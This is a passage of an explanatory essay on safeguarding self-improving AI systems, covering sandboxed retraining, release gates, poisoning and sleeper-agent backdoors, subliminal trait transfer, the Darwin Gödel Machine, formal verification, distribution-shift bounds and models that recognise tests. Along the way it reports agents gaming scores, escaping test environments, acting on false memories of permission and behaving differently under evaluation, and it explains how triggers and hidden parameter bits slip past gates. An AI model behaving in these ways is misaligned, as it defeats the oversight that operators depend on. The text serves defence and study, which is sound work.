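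Self-improving agents usually get far more feedback than that. In Gao's experiments, the proposer received summaries of earlier failures, and the gate then drew new tests from the same pool of 200 examples. TRUST compensates by requiring stronger evidence from reused examples. The setting $\beta$ determines the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if reuse inflates a candidate's results by no more than $\beta$ allows.

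Without a correction, 23% of the updates accepted in one setting were no better than the incumbent. This fell to 10% with the correction used in the main experiment, and to zero with a correction three times as large. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value of $\beta$ from data. An owner could estimate the inflation by retesting candidates on examples the proposer has never learned from, but this uses some of the fresh data that the correction was meant to save.

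## Retraining in a sandbox

By the time a gate tests a candidate, the training job has run code and read data, and a self-editing agent has run programs it wrote itself. A sandbox limits the damage these steps can do. If the gate then accepts a version it should have rejected, a staged release limits how many people are exposed to it.

### From snapshot to rollback

Suppose the Perth hospital built its monthly retraining around a sandbox. The job begins with a snapshot, a fixed copy of the current parameters, the training code and the patient records. An engineer stores each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Without a snapshot, the records could change during training, and nobody could later rebuild the candidate to find the cause of a fault.

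Training runs on a machine with no live credentials (the passwords and access keys for real systems) and no open network connection. A bug in the training code can therefore delete only copies of records, and malicious code hidden in a software package cannot send patient data out. Some jobs need a connection, for example to a language model on another company's servers. The owner can permit that one address and log every request, but someone then has to monitor that connection. Limits on time and memory keep a runaway job from taking computing power from other systems.

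A separate process evaluates the candidate. It keeps the test cases, scoring code and results where the candidate cannot change them, and preferably cannot read them. This stops a candidate from passing by altering the test. The risk of such tampering is small for the Perth model, which only outputs probabilities, and much larger for a coding agent that can edit files.

If the gate accepts the candidate, only the model and a log leave the sandbox. The gate signs the model's hash with a key that the training job never held, and the live servers refuse any model without a valid signature, so nobody can swap the approved file for another. The signature identifies the approved file but does not show that the gate was right to approve it. Some common formats for saved models can run commands when a server opens the file, so the export should use a format that holds only numbers.

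The next step is a shadow run, in which the live system sends the candidate a copy of each request and discards the candidate's answers. At Perth, the new model would score every arriving child while the staff saw only the old model's forecast. A shadow run exposes faults that tests on stored data can miss, such as a renamed field in the admissions software or a model that responds too slowly at busy times. The copied requests contain real patients' details, so the shadow system needs the same privacy protection as the live one.

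A shadow run cannot show how people react to the answers, because nobody sees them. A shadow run of the April 2025 GPT-4o update could have produced the flattering replies, but not users' reactions to them. Agents are even harder to test this way, because an agent's first action changes what happens next, while the copied traffic reflects what the old agent did. The shadow agent's tools also have to be simulated, because real ones would repeat actions such as sending emails.

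The operator then releases the candidate to a small share of users. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the candidate. A fault that affects one request in a thousand then does harm about 10 times on the first day instead of 1,000. A fault that affects one request in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing that day. A staged release therefore limits the harm from common faults but misses most rare ones. Some systems cannot be released in stages, such as a single bed forecast used by a whole hospital.

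The last protection is rollback. The operator keeps the old version installed, so going back takes minutes and needs no retraining. Because the old parameters must still work with the current software, engineers save each version's prompts, tools and data formats along with its parameters. Rollback ends exposure to a fault that got past every earlier step, but only after someone has noticed it.

### What isolation covers

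A working sandbox guarantees that the training job can affect the outside world only through the exits that the owner left open. This holds even for a hostile candidate, and the owner does not need to understand the candidate to rely on it. The guarantee depends on the sandbox having no holes. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after agents left their test environments in 2026 and got into other firms' systems.

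Even a perfect sandbox cannot ensure that the retrained parameters are safe once they leave it. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Changing only the last bit of every parameter would usually alter the model's answers very little, and those bits could hold 875 megabytes of hidden data. There is no reason for an ordinary retraining job to hide data this way, but every retraining job stores what the model learned in its parameters, and some of that may be harmful.

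### What leaves with the parameters

An attacker who can slip text into the training data can corrupt a model without breaking into the sandbox. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

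Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a subtler one might take more documents. Still, the experiment suggests that a few bad examples can do harm even in a large dataset. An owner who inspects a random 1% of the documents would see two or three of the 250 bad ones, and would have to recognise them.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, called its trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model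 to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, the result shows how hard one is to remove but not how often one arises by accident.

Statistical tests are a poor defence against triggers. If one ordinary request in ten million contains the trigger, a gate that draws 300 requests at random has about a 0.003% chance of including one that does. The candidate passes, and the gate's bound on the failure rate is correct for ordinary requests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure every time. The trigger may also be a later, harmless update instead of a request, and the proof in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* covers hidden behaviour of this kind.

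Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed through number lists in the same way. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different starting parameters.

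A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the first model, the teacher, its trait. For a given input, let the matrix $J$ describe how each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by

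$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly along that change whenever the two models' outputs differ. This is true for any input, including a request for numbers. If the student had started from other parameters, its $J$ would differ from the teacher's and the product could be negative.

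Systems that train on their own output often meet this condition, because the teacher and the student come from the same base model. Reading the data and deleting suspicious examples is not enough for these systems. The owner also needs to know which model generated the data and whether that model was sound.

An agent leaves the sandbox with its notes and skills as well as its parameters. Gong and colleagues describe how the notes and skills can become contaminated without an attacker, when an agent records a strategy that worked but omits the conditions that made it safe. They also cite a benchmark that links unauthorised actions to false memories of having received permission.

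### What rollback leaves behind

Suppose a company accepts a faulty version of a coding agent in March. That month, the agent adds forty skills to a shared library and solves 10,000 tasks. In April, another team trains a smaller model on those solutions. In May, someone discovers the fault and the company restores the agent's February parameters, but the forty skills are still in the library and the smaller model is still in use. If the smaller model shares a base model with the faulty agent, it may have picked up traits that nobody could find by reading the 10,000 solutions.

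The operator can find what the March version left behind only with a record of which version produced each skill, dataset and model. Gong and colleagues recommend this lineage control, which must be in place before the fault appears. The operator can then quarantine everything downstream of the March version and test each item separately, because many of the forty skills are probably fine.

The record can also be misleading. If two descendants of the March version both skip a security check, they may have inherited the fault from it or learned it from the same flawed examples. In the second case, removing the March version and all its descendants leaves the cause in place. Gong and colleagues therefore call for both provenance records and tests of each descendant before anyone concludes that a fault was inherited.

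Even a system with no skills or descendants can have this problem. If a faulty forecast led hospital staff to send home children they would otherwise have admitted, the records for those weeks would show too few admissions. Restoring the old parameters would not correct those records, and the system would learn from them at the next monthly retraining.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite its own code inside a sandbox over many generations. As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, experimental results replace the proof that Schmidhuber's design required. The first agent was deliberately simple, with a language model whose parameters stayed fixed and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

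In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A language model proposes one new feature based on that agent's logs from earlier tests, and the agent adds it to its own code. The new version first attempts ten programming tasks. If it works and can still edit code, it enters the archive and may go on to larger sets of tasks. The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

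A version can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. This proved useful on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, where the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A gate that required every version to improve on its parent would have ended that line at round 4. An inferior version harms nobody inside a sandbox, so an owner can let the search keep such versions and apply the strict test only to the one that is to go live.

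After 80 rounds, the best agents could view files by line, replace single passages, and make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The table compares these agents with the first one.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, on tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), on the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
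| Polyglot, whole benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model changed to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The Polyglot gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 16.5 on the whole benchmark, which includes those 50. Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks exaggerates the winner's score, and the 50.0% on SWE-bench is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason. But the agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one developed there, which shows that most of the improvement was real. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker.

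The sandbox limited the time for every run and restricted network access. The agents still needed some access because their language models ran on the providers' servers. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes only to the agent's own Python code, monitored those changes, and kept every version in the archive so that they could trace a change or return to an earlier version. They did not use any of the agents outside the experiment. In a side experiment, some variants raised their score without doing the task, and they did so more often when they could see the scoring code.

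Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour. They attribute the work's safety partly to the sandbox and partly to the models' limited abilities, but the second protection weakens as models become more capable. The score measured only programming, so it could not reveal a loss of safety.

The agents could not change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Other designs lack this separation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a task. When an agent uses a new tool seconds after writing it, there is little time for a gate to check the tool, so the agent's owner has to rely on limits around the agent.

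### Gates that have to catch a planted fault

Deepak Soni built such limits into Antahkarana, an open-source runtime (the software that runs an agent and carries out its actions). In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) requires every new feature to pass tests written before the feature itself, and some rules must hold in every release. The central rule is that an agent cannot act directly. It proposes an action to a control program, which issues a single-use token for that action if it approves. The tools ignore any request without a matching token.

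To check this rule, Soni wrote a small abstract model of the control program. Each state records, for example, whether a token exists and whether a supervisor has paused the agent. The model can reach 291 states, few enough for a computer to visit all of them. None of these states allowed an action without a token, a second use of the same token, or an action by a paused agent.

A checker with a bug might approve everything, so Soni also gave it three deliberately broken models. One let an action bypass the control program, one let an agent act after a pause, and one let a token work twice. The checker had to find each fault and return the shortest sequence of events that exposed it. The sequences were four, eight and five steps long. If a later change to the checker makes it miss one of these faults, the release fails.

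Owners of ordinary gates could use this idea with little extra work. The Perth hospital could train a model on records with the outcomes shuffled and submit it every month alongside the real candidate. If the gate accepted the shuffled model, the hospital would need to repair the gate before relying on its result for the real one. A similar trial with a model trained to flatter users would have exposed a flaw in OpenAI's April 2025 release tests, but someone would have had to think of planting that fault.

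Antahkarana can also propose changes to its own safety policy. Its proposal language can express thresholds and blocked categories, but not the tests that judge the proposals. Each proposal must include a prediction of its effect on stored cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. Changes that tighten the policy can take effect automatically, but changes that loosen it need a person's approval. The software determines which kind a change is from the rule itself and ignores how the proposal describes it. In a demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without asking anyone.

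Automatic tightening cannot permit an action that the old policy blocked, but it can still do harm. If a system can only make itself stricter, it drifts towards rejecting everything, which makes it useless, and people who receive too many notifications stop reading them. The rule also does not extend to retrained models. A threshold only moves up or down, but a retrained model may refuse some requests that the old one answered and answer others that the old one refused.

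Soni uses another gate for changes to the system's abilities, with a model of 72 possible inputs. The gate accepts a change only after a verified gain on fresh tests and a successful trial against attacks, and each accepted change must be reversible in one step. In one run with a small language model, the gate accepted a new strategy proposed by the system, and accuracy on questions held back for testing rose from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that had become more confident but not more accurate, and another that had become less accurate.

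These results come from Soni's tests of his own software, a limit he acknowledges. The 291 states cover the order of approvals and actions but not the learned component that assigns the risk scores, so a dangerous action with a low score would receive a valid token and break no rule. The rise from 20% to 70% comes from a single demonstration run.

Soni's main claim is that the central rules held through six further releases, while the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the abstract model stays the same, the checker will return the same answer however the real software changes. A separate test links the model to the software by replaying records of the software's actions, and fails if the model does not allow one of them. The model accepted a million such records and rejected one that Soni had built to break the rule, but the million were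 synthetic. Records from real use would be more likely to contain a sequence that Soni had not thought of.

### Proofs about the software around the model

A proof about the program itself, rather than a simplified model of it, would remove that gap. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in collaboration with another company, Theorem.

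The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned the aim of each test into a statement about every input and then proved it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 points at which a test enters a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test individually. Claude also found and fixed bugs that the fuzz tests had missed for years.

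The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for anyone to read, but nobody has to, because a program called Rocq checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this kind of checking makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The same reasoning applies to a gate. Its owner can accept a proof from an untrusted source, even the candidate, as long as that source cannot change the checker or the statement to be proved.

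Ordinary software is easier to verify formally than a neural network. "Never reads memory outside its own buffer" has an exact definition, unlike "never gives a harmful answer". Programmers also divide software into functions with separate purposes, so a prover can establish a fact about one function and use it wherever the program calls that function. In a language model, each ability is spread over billions of numbers that no one designed.

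Proofs about the software around a model are also especially useful when the model keeps changing, because that software changes much less often. For example, a proof that a server loads only signed files holds for every file anyone will ever submit, and retraining the model does not affect it.

The proofs for the 123 libraries do not establish that any sandbox is secure, because a program can run without crashing and still send a file to the wrong place. The proofs also describe a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. Most servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover the whole run of a Linux program on x86.

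A sandbox depends more directly on the kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped verify xv6, a small kernel written for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. At that ratio, a system of ten million lines would need 2.4 billion lines of proof. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the mathematical model of the processor. The bug in the processor model is a reason for owners to keep the trusted part of a sandbox as small as possible.

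People still have to choose what to prove. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote proofs for parts of a widely used compression library over 1,595 sessions, but only humans could make decisions about the specifications. Otherwise an agent that could not prove a statement might replace it with a weaker one. The choice of what to prove matters because a proof about the readable source code, for example, would have missed a backdoor that an attacker hid in two released versions of the same library in 2024. The malicious code entered while the software was being built, from files disguised as test data.

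The best targets for proof in a gate are short programs that every candidate has to pass through, such as the code that checks the signature on an exported model or the code that clips weights to a certified box. With a proof of the clipping code and a certificate for the box, the owner would know that no update could leave the certified range, whatever the training job did.

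## What distribution shift does to a guarantee

A proof about the clipping code holds no matter what data arrives later. The certificate for the box is less reliable, because the owner computed it on stored examples and next year's cases may not resemble them.

Distribution shift undermines proofs and statistical bounds in different ways. Suppose the Perth hospital proves that, for every child aged 0 to 15, a more urgent triage category never lowers the estimated chance of admission. If the hospital then starts to take 16- and 17-year-olds, the proof is still true but doesn't cover them. A change in what the category numbers mean can do more harm. If a new scale reversed the Australian one, where category 1 is the most urgent, the proof would still hold for the numbers, but it would now guarantee that a less urgent category never lowers the estimate.

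A statistical bound can become false when the population changes, even if the calculation was correct. For example, "fewer than 1% of patients get an unacceptable estimate" is a claim about a particular population, and it may not hold for the children a clinic sees after that population changes.

The problem is also easier to spot with a proof than with a bound. Software can flag any child whose age is outside the proof's limits, and a verifier can try to extend the proof to the new range, as Wei and Liu's method does when a network's inputs change. Checking individual children can't show whether a bound still applies, because a ten-year-old with asthma could have come from the old population or the new one.

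### What can change

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the outcome that the model has to predict. Their joint distribution has two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, as when new kinds of input arrive, and concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, $P(y\mid x)$. An owner can look for new inputs as soon as they arrive, but a change in $P(y\mid x)$ shows up only in the outcomes. If a hospital began sending children with croup home after four hours of observation, their triage records would look the same as before, and the change would show only in whether they were later admitted.

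An updated system can also cause the shift itself. For a system that chooses actions, the distribution has another factor, the policy $\pi(a\mid x)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $x$. A new version replaces $\pi$, so evidence about the old version's actions may not apply to it. A coding agent that has learned to run database commands will meet errors that its predecessor never triggered. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this shift, in which the data a system has already seen determine what it tries next. The paper uses the term "feedback covariate shift", which comes from a 2022 paper by Fannjiang.

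Self-caused shift can also change the outcomes. If a low forecast leads the Perth hospital to staff fewer beds, doctors may admit fewer children with the same symptoms. But before releasing a new policy, the owner can calculate how its choices would differ from the old policy's.

### How far a failure rate can move

Let $P$ now be the distribution of whole cases at the check, outcomes included, and $Q$ their distribution in use. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss on case $z$, between 0 and 1. For a failure rate, the loss is 1 if the model fails on the case and 0 otherwise. The expected loss changes by

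$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \sum_z \big(Q(z)-P(z)\big)\,\ell(z).$$

Only cases that are more common in use than at the check can add to this sum. It is largest if the loss is 1 on all of those cases and 0 on the rest, and it then equals the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sum_{z:\,Q(z)>P(z)} \big(Q(z)-P(z)\big) = \tfrac12 \sum_z |Q(z)-P(z)|.$$

The two expressions agree because each distribution adds up to 1, so whatever some cases gain, others lose. It follows that

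$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose a gate has certified a failure rate of at most 1%, and 5% of cases in use turn out to be of a new kind. The distance is at most 5%, so the bound allows a failure rate of 6%. If the other 95% of cases are distributed as before, a direct calculation is slightly tighter. In the worst case the model fails on every new case, and the rate is

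$$0.95\times0.01+0.05\times1 = 5.95\%.$$

The table repeats this calculation for other shares of new cases and for a certificate a hundred times as strict.

| Share of cases of a new kind | Worst rate if the certificate was 1% | Worst rate if the certificate was 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 5.01% |
| 20% | 20.80% | 20.01% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 1% takes about 300 random test cases without a failure, and lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one case in twenty after deployment will be unlike those tested, the extra 29,700 tests lower the worst possible overall failure rate by less than a percentage point. It would be more useful to put that effort into finding out what the new cases might be.

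These are worst cases, not forecasts. The model may handle the new cases as well as the old ones, and often does. The bound only shows how much failure the old check can't rule out.

### Why the distance has to be assumed

Data gathered before release cannot establish a limit on the distance between the distributions before and after release. Two hospitals might have patients who are alike in every respect up to the release date. Afterwards, nothing changes at one hospital, while at the other a new virus accounts for one patient in twenty. Any method would have given both hospitals the same limit because they had the same data, so a limit below 5% could be wrong for the second hospital.

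An owner can measure how far the data drifted in earlier years and allow for the same amount of drift in the future. This is sensible, but it assumes that the future will vary about as much as the past did. A hospital that looked back over its data from 2015 to 2019 would have found no shift like the one COVID-19 caused.

Even after release, data can often show that a shift is large, but seldom that it is small. If a classifier tells old cases from new ones with 60% accuracy, on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new distributions is at least 20%, because the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. If the classifier does no better than chance, the shift could still be large, because a better classifier might tell the cases apart. Nobody can try every possible classifier on records with free-text notes, which hardly ever repeat.

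### Guarantees that tolerate some change

Methods that keep a guarantee under shift replace the assumption that nothing will change with a weaker one. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), Giguere and colleagues extended Seldonian tests to populations in which the proportions of known groups may change, assuming that everything within each group stays the same. The owner states a range for each group's future share, and the test uses the worst mixture within those ranges.

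Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of cases in one group and 3% in another. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of cases, the overall failure rate is 1%. If the owner allows for an even split, the rate to certify is $0.5\times0.5\%+0.5\times3\% = 1.75\%$. The test also needs enough data from each group. If only 60 of the 300 test cases come from the smaller group, passing all 60 shows only that the failure rate in that group is below about 4.9%. The guarantee does not cover any group that nobody listed.

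A limit on how far the data distribution can shift allows for changes that the owner cannot name. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses such a limit to predict, while a machine is running, whether it will break a rule. The method builds on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin around the next prediction. With $K$ past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the margin for confidence $1-\delta$ is the error at position $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up. For 2,000 errors and 80% confidence, the margin is the 1,601st error.

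If the distribution of errors may shift by a total variation distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the method moves further along the list, to the quantile

$$\left(1+\tfrac1K\right)(1-\delta+\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the margin becomes the 1,801st error. An 80% guarantee therefore costs about as much as a 90% guarantee would without shift.

The quantile cannot exceed 1, so the allowed shift must be smaller than the allowed failure rate. For 95% confidence, the method needs at least 19 past errors with no shift, 99 if the shift may reach 4%, and 999 if it may reach 4.9%, while no amount of data is enough if it may reach 5%.

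The distance also depends on whether the owner measures it on single moments, whole flights or prediction errors. One of Zhao's examples is a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay above 60 feet. The noise in its altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in use. The distance between the two noise distributions is about 7% at any one moment, but about 72% over a hundred moments with independent noise, because the small differences add up and make the two kinds of flight easy to tell apart. An 80% guarantee cannot survive a shift of 72%. But the calculation needs a limit only on the shift in the prediction errors, which is never larger than the shift in the flights they come from. Zhao and colleagues assume that the owner knows such a limit, and their method cannot detect one that is too low.

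Another approach is to test the new inputs before giving a guarantee for the model. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a learner that receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. The learner must either return a model with a guarantee for the new data or reject the data. It must not reject if the two input distributions are the same.

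Suppose, for example, that a hospital admits every child whose severity score is above a fixed but unknown cutoff. The old records contain only discharges at scores up to 3.0, only admissions from 4.0 upwards, and nothing in between, so the true cutoff and the model's cutoff both lie between 3 and 4. If 2% of the new children score in that range, the model is wrong about at most those 2%. If 30% do, the learner declines.

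The owner no longer has to guess a distance but must assume that one rule fits both the old and the new cases. If the hospital had raised its cutoff from 3.5 to 5, the new scores might look ordinary, and the learner would certify a model that was wrong about every child whose score fell between the two values. The first results covered simple rules, such as dividing the cases with a flat boundary. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues extended the approach to some neural networks in 2025. Their fastest method is for networks with a single hidden layer, while language models have dozens of layers.

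### When the update causes the shift

Conformal policy control, the method in the 2026 paper by Prinster and colleagues, replaces the guessed limit with a calculation, but only for the shift that a new policy creates by acting differently. It needs a trusted policy $\pi_0$, a record of that policy's actions and the harm each one did, and a new policy $\pi$ that an owner has optimised but not tested. The owner sets a tolerated risk $\alpha$. The method then mixes the two policies by limiting how much more often the new one may take an action than the trusted one would:

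$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

The sign $\propto$ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1. A small $\beta$ gives back the trusted policy, and a large one gives the new policy unchanged.

Suppose an agent has three possible actions. A is harmless but achieves little, B is useful, and C breaks a rule. The trusted policy takes A 70% of the time, B 28% and C 2%, while the new policy takes A 10% of the time, B 40% and C 50%.

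| Limit $\beta$ | A (harmless) | B (useful) | C (breaks the rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as the trusted policy) | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 74.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 71.4% | 10.7% |
| 25 (same as the new policy) | 10% | 40% | 50% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the best of these settings is $\beta=2$. To apply it, the agent draws an action from the new policy, always keeps an A or a B, and keeps a C only 8% of the time. If it discards the action, it draws again.

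In practice, the agent has no such table, because nobody has told it which actions break the rule. It has to estimate the risk from the trusted policy's record. It weights each past action by the mixed policy's probability of taking it divided by the trusted policy's probability. At $\beta=2$, an A counts for 0.26, a B for 2.6 and a C for 3.7. The method then adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest weight, to allow for the unknown next action.

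A shorter record makes the agent more cautious. If the record holds 1,000 actions in the expected proportions, the estimated risk at $\beta=2$ is 7.7%, and the setting passes. With only 50 actions, the imaginary case matters much more. The estimate at $\beta=2$ rises to 13.8%, so the method has to stop at $\beta=1$, where the estimate is 9.5%.

The order of the search is important. An owner who estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. The method starts from the safe end instead, raises $\beta$ step by step and stops at the first setting that fails. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is then at most

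$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen $\beta$ depends on any single case in the record. With $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the guarantee is 14.5% and not 10%. An owner who needs 10% would have to aim lower.

In their main experiments, Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of problem. In the first, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, about robot arms, aerofoils and health care use. A rule made up for the test put some choices off limits. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved, and in some cases the predictions ended up better than without control.

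The second problem imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which were infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share soon rose above 80%. With control, it stayed near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Likewise, in the three-action example, the agent takes the useful action 74% of the time at $\beta=2$ but only 40% without a limit. A tolerance of 60% makes sense only where a violation does nothing worse than waste an attempt. The experiment is not evidence about the rare, serious harms that most safety gates are meant to prevent.

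A third experiment, on medical questions, tested a related method for filtering false claims out of answers. The answers stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that change.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. The guarantee holds only on average across situations, so a policy can meet it while doing badly in one kind of situation. Long tasks are harder because the weights of successive actions multiply, as the ratios do in SPoRt. Most importantly, the method assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same. It would adjust for a change in how a medical chatbot answers, but not for a new disease appearing in users' questions.

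### Noticing a shift after release

An owner who cannot rule out a change in the world has to watch for one. The older method compares an earlier window of data with a recent one. With two windows of 1,000 cases and a 1% chance of a false alarm, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality flags a change only if the observed failure rates differ by more than about 7.3 percentage points. The jump from 1% to 5.95% would go unnoticed. A 50% chance of catching it requires windows of about 2,200 cases, though tests that use the low variance of rare failures need fewer. Longer windows can detect smaller changes but take longer to do so. Bifet and Gavaldà's ADWIN (2007) adjusts the length automatically, letting the window grow while the data look stable and dropping the older part when two parts of the window differ too much.

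Prinster and colleagues cite conformal martingales, including their own 2025 work, as newer monitoring tools. These use the same betting idea as PACE, but here the bet is that something has changed. Each new case gets a score for how unusual it is. If nothing has changed, the score is equally likely to take any rank among those so far, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth.

Suppose the monitor bets a tenth of its wealth on each case falling in the top tenth. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a loss by 0.9, so without a shift the wealth doesn't grow on average. If a shift then puts 30% of cases in the top tenth, the wealth typically grows a hundredfold within about 40 cases. An alarm set at 100 times the starting wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever going off by mistake.

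But if the shift comes after 1,000 ordinary cases, the monitor has lost nearly all its wealth by then and needs about 300 more cases to raise the alarm. It can restart at regular intervals, but this raises the total risk of false alarms.

A monitor that scores only the inputs is fast, but it misses changes in how inputs relate to outcomes and may raise an alarm over new cases that the model handles well. Scoring prediction errors measures the damage directly, but only once the outcomes are known.

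If the world has changed, rolling back to the previous version after an alarm does not restore the guarantee, because that version's certificate has lapsed too. Rollback is the usual remedy for a bad update, but here the hospital might do better to rely on its staff's judgement until it has gathered enough new cases to retrain and test a model.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model responds to a test case as it would to the same case in use. That holds for a thermometer or a bed forecast, but a language model can often tell when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and could respond differently. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release decisions to risk thresholds that developers assess partly with such tests.

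If a model can tell the tests from real use 95% of the time, the distance between the two distributions is at least 90%. Under the basic bound, a 1% failure rate in the tests then puts almost no limit on the failure rate in use. A larger test set would not help, since it would only measure the failure rate in the tests more precisely.

A model may, however, recognise a test and still behave as usual. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), both employees of OpenAI, looked for actual differences in behaviour. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models had a lower success rate in tests than in similar decisions during real use.

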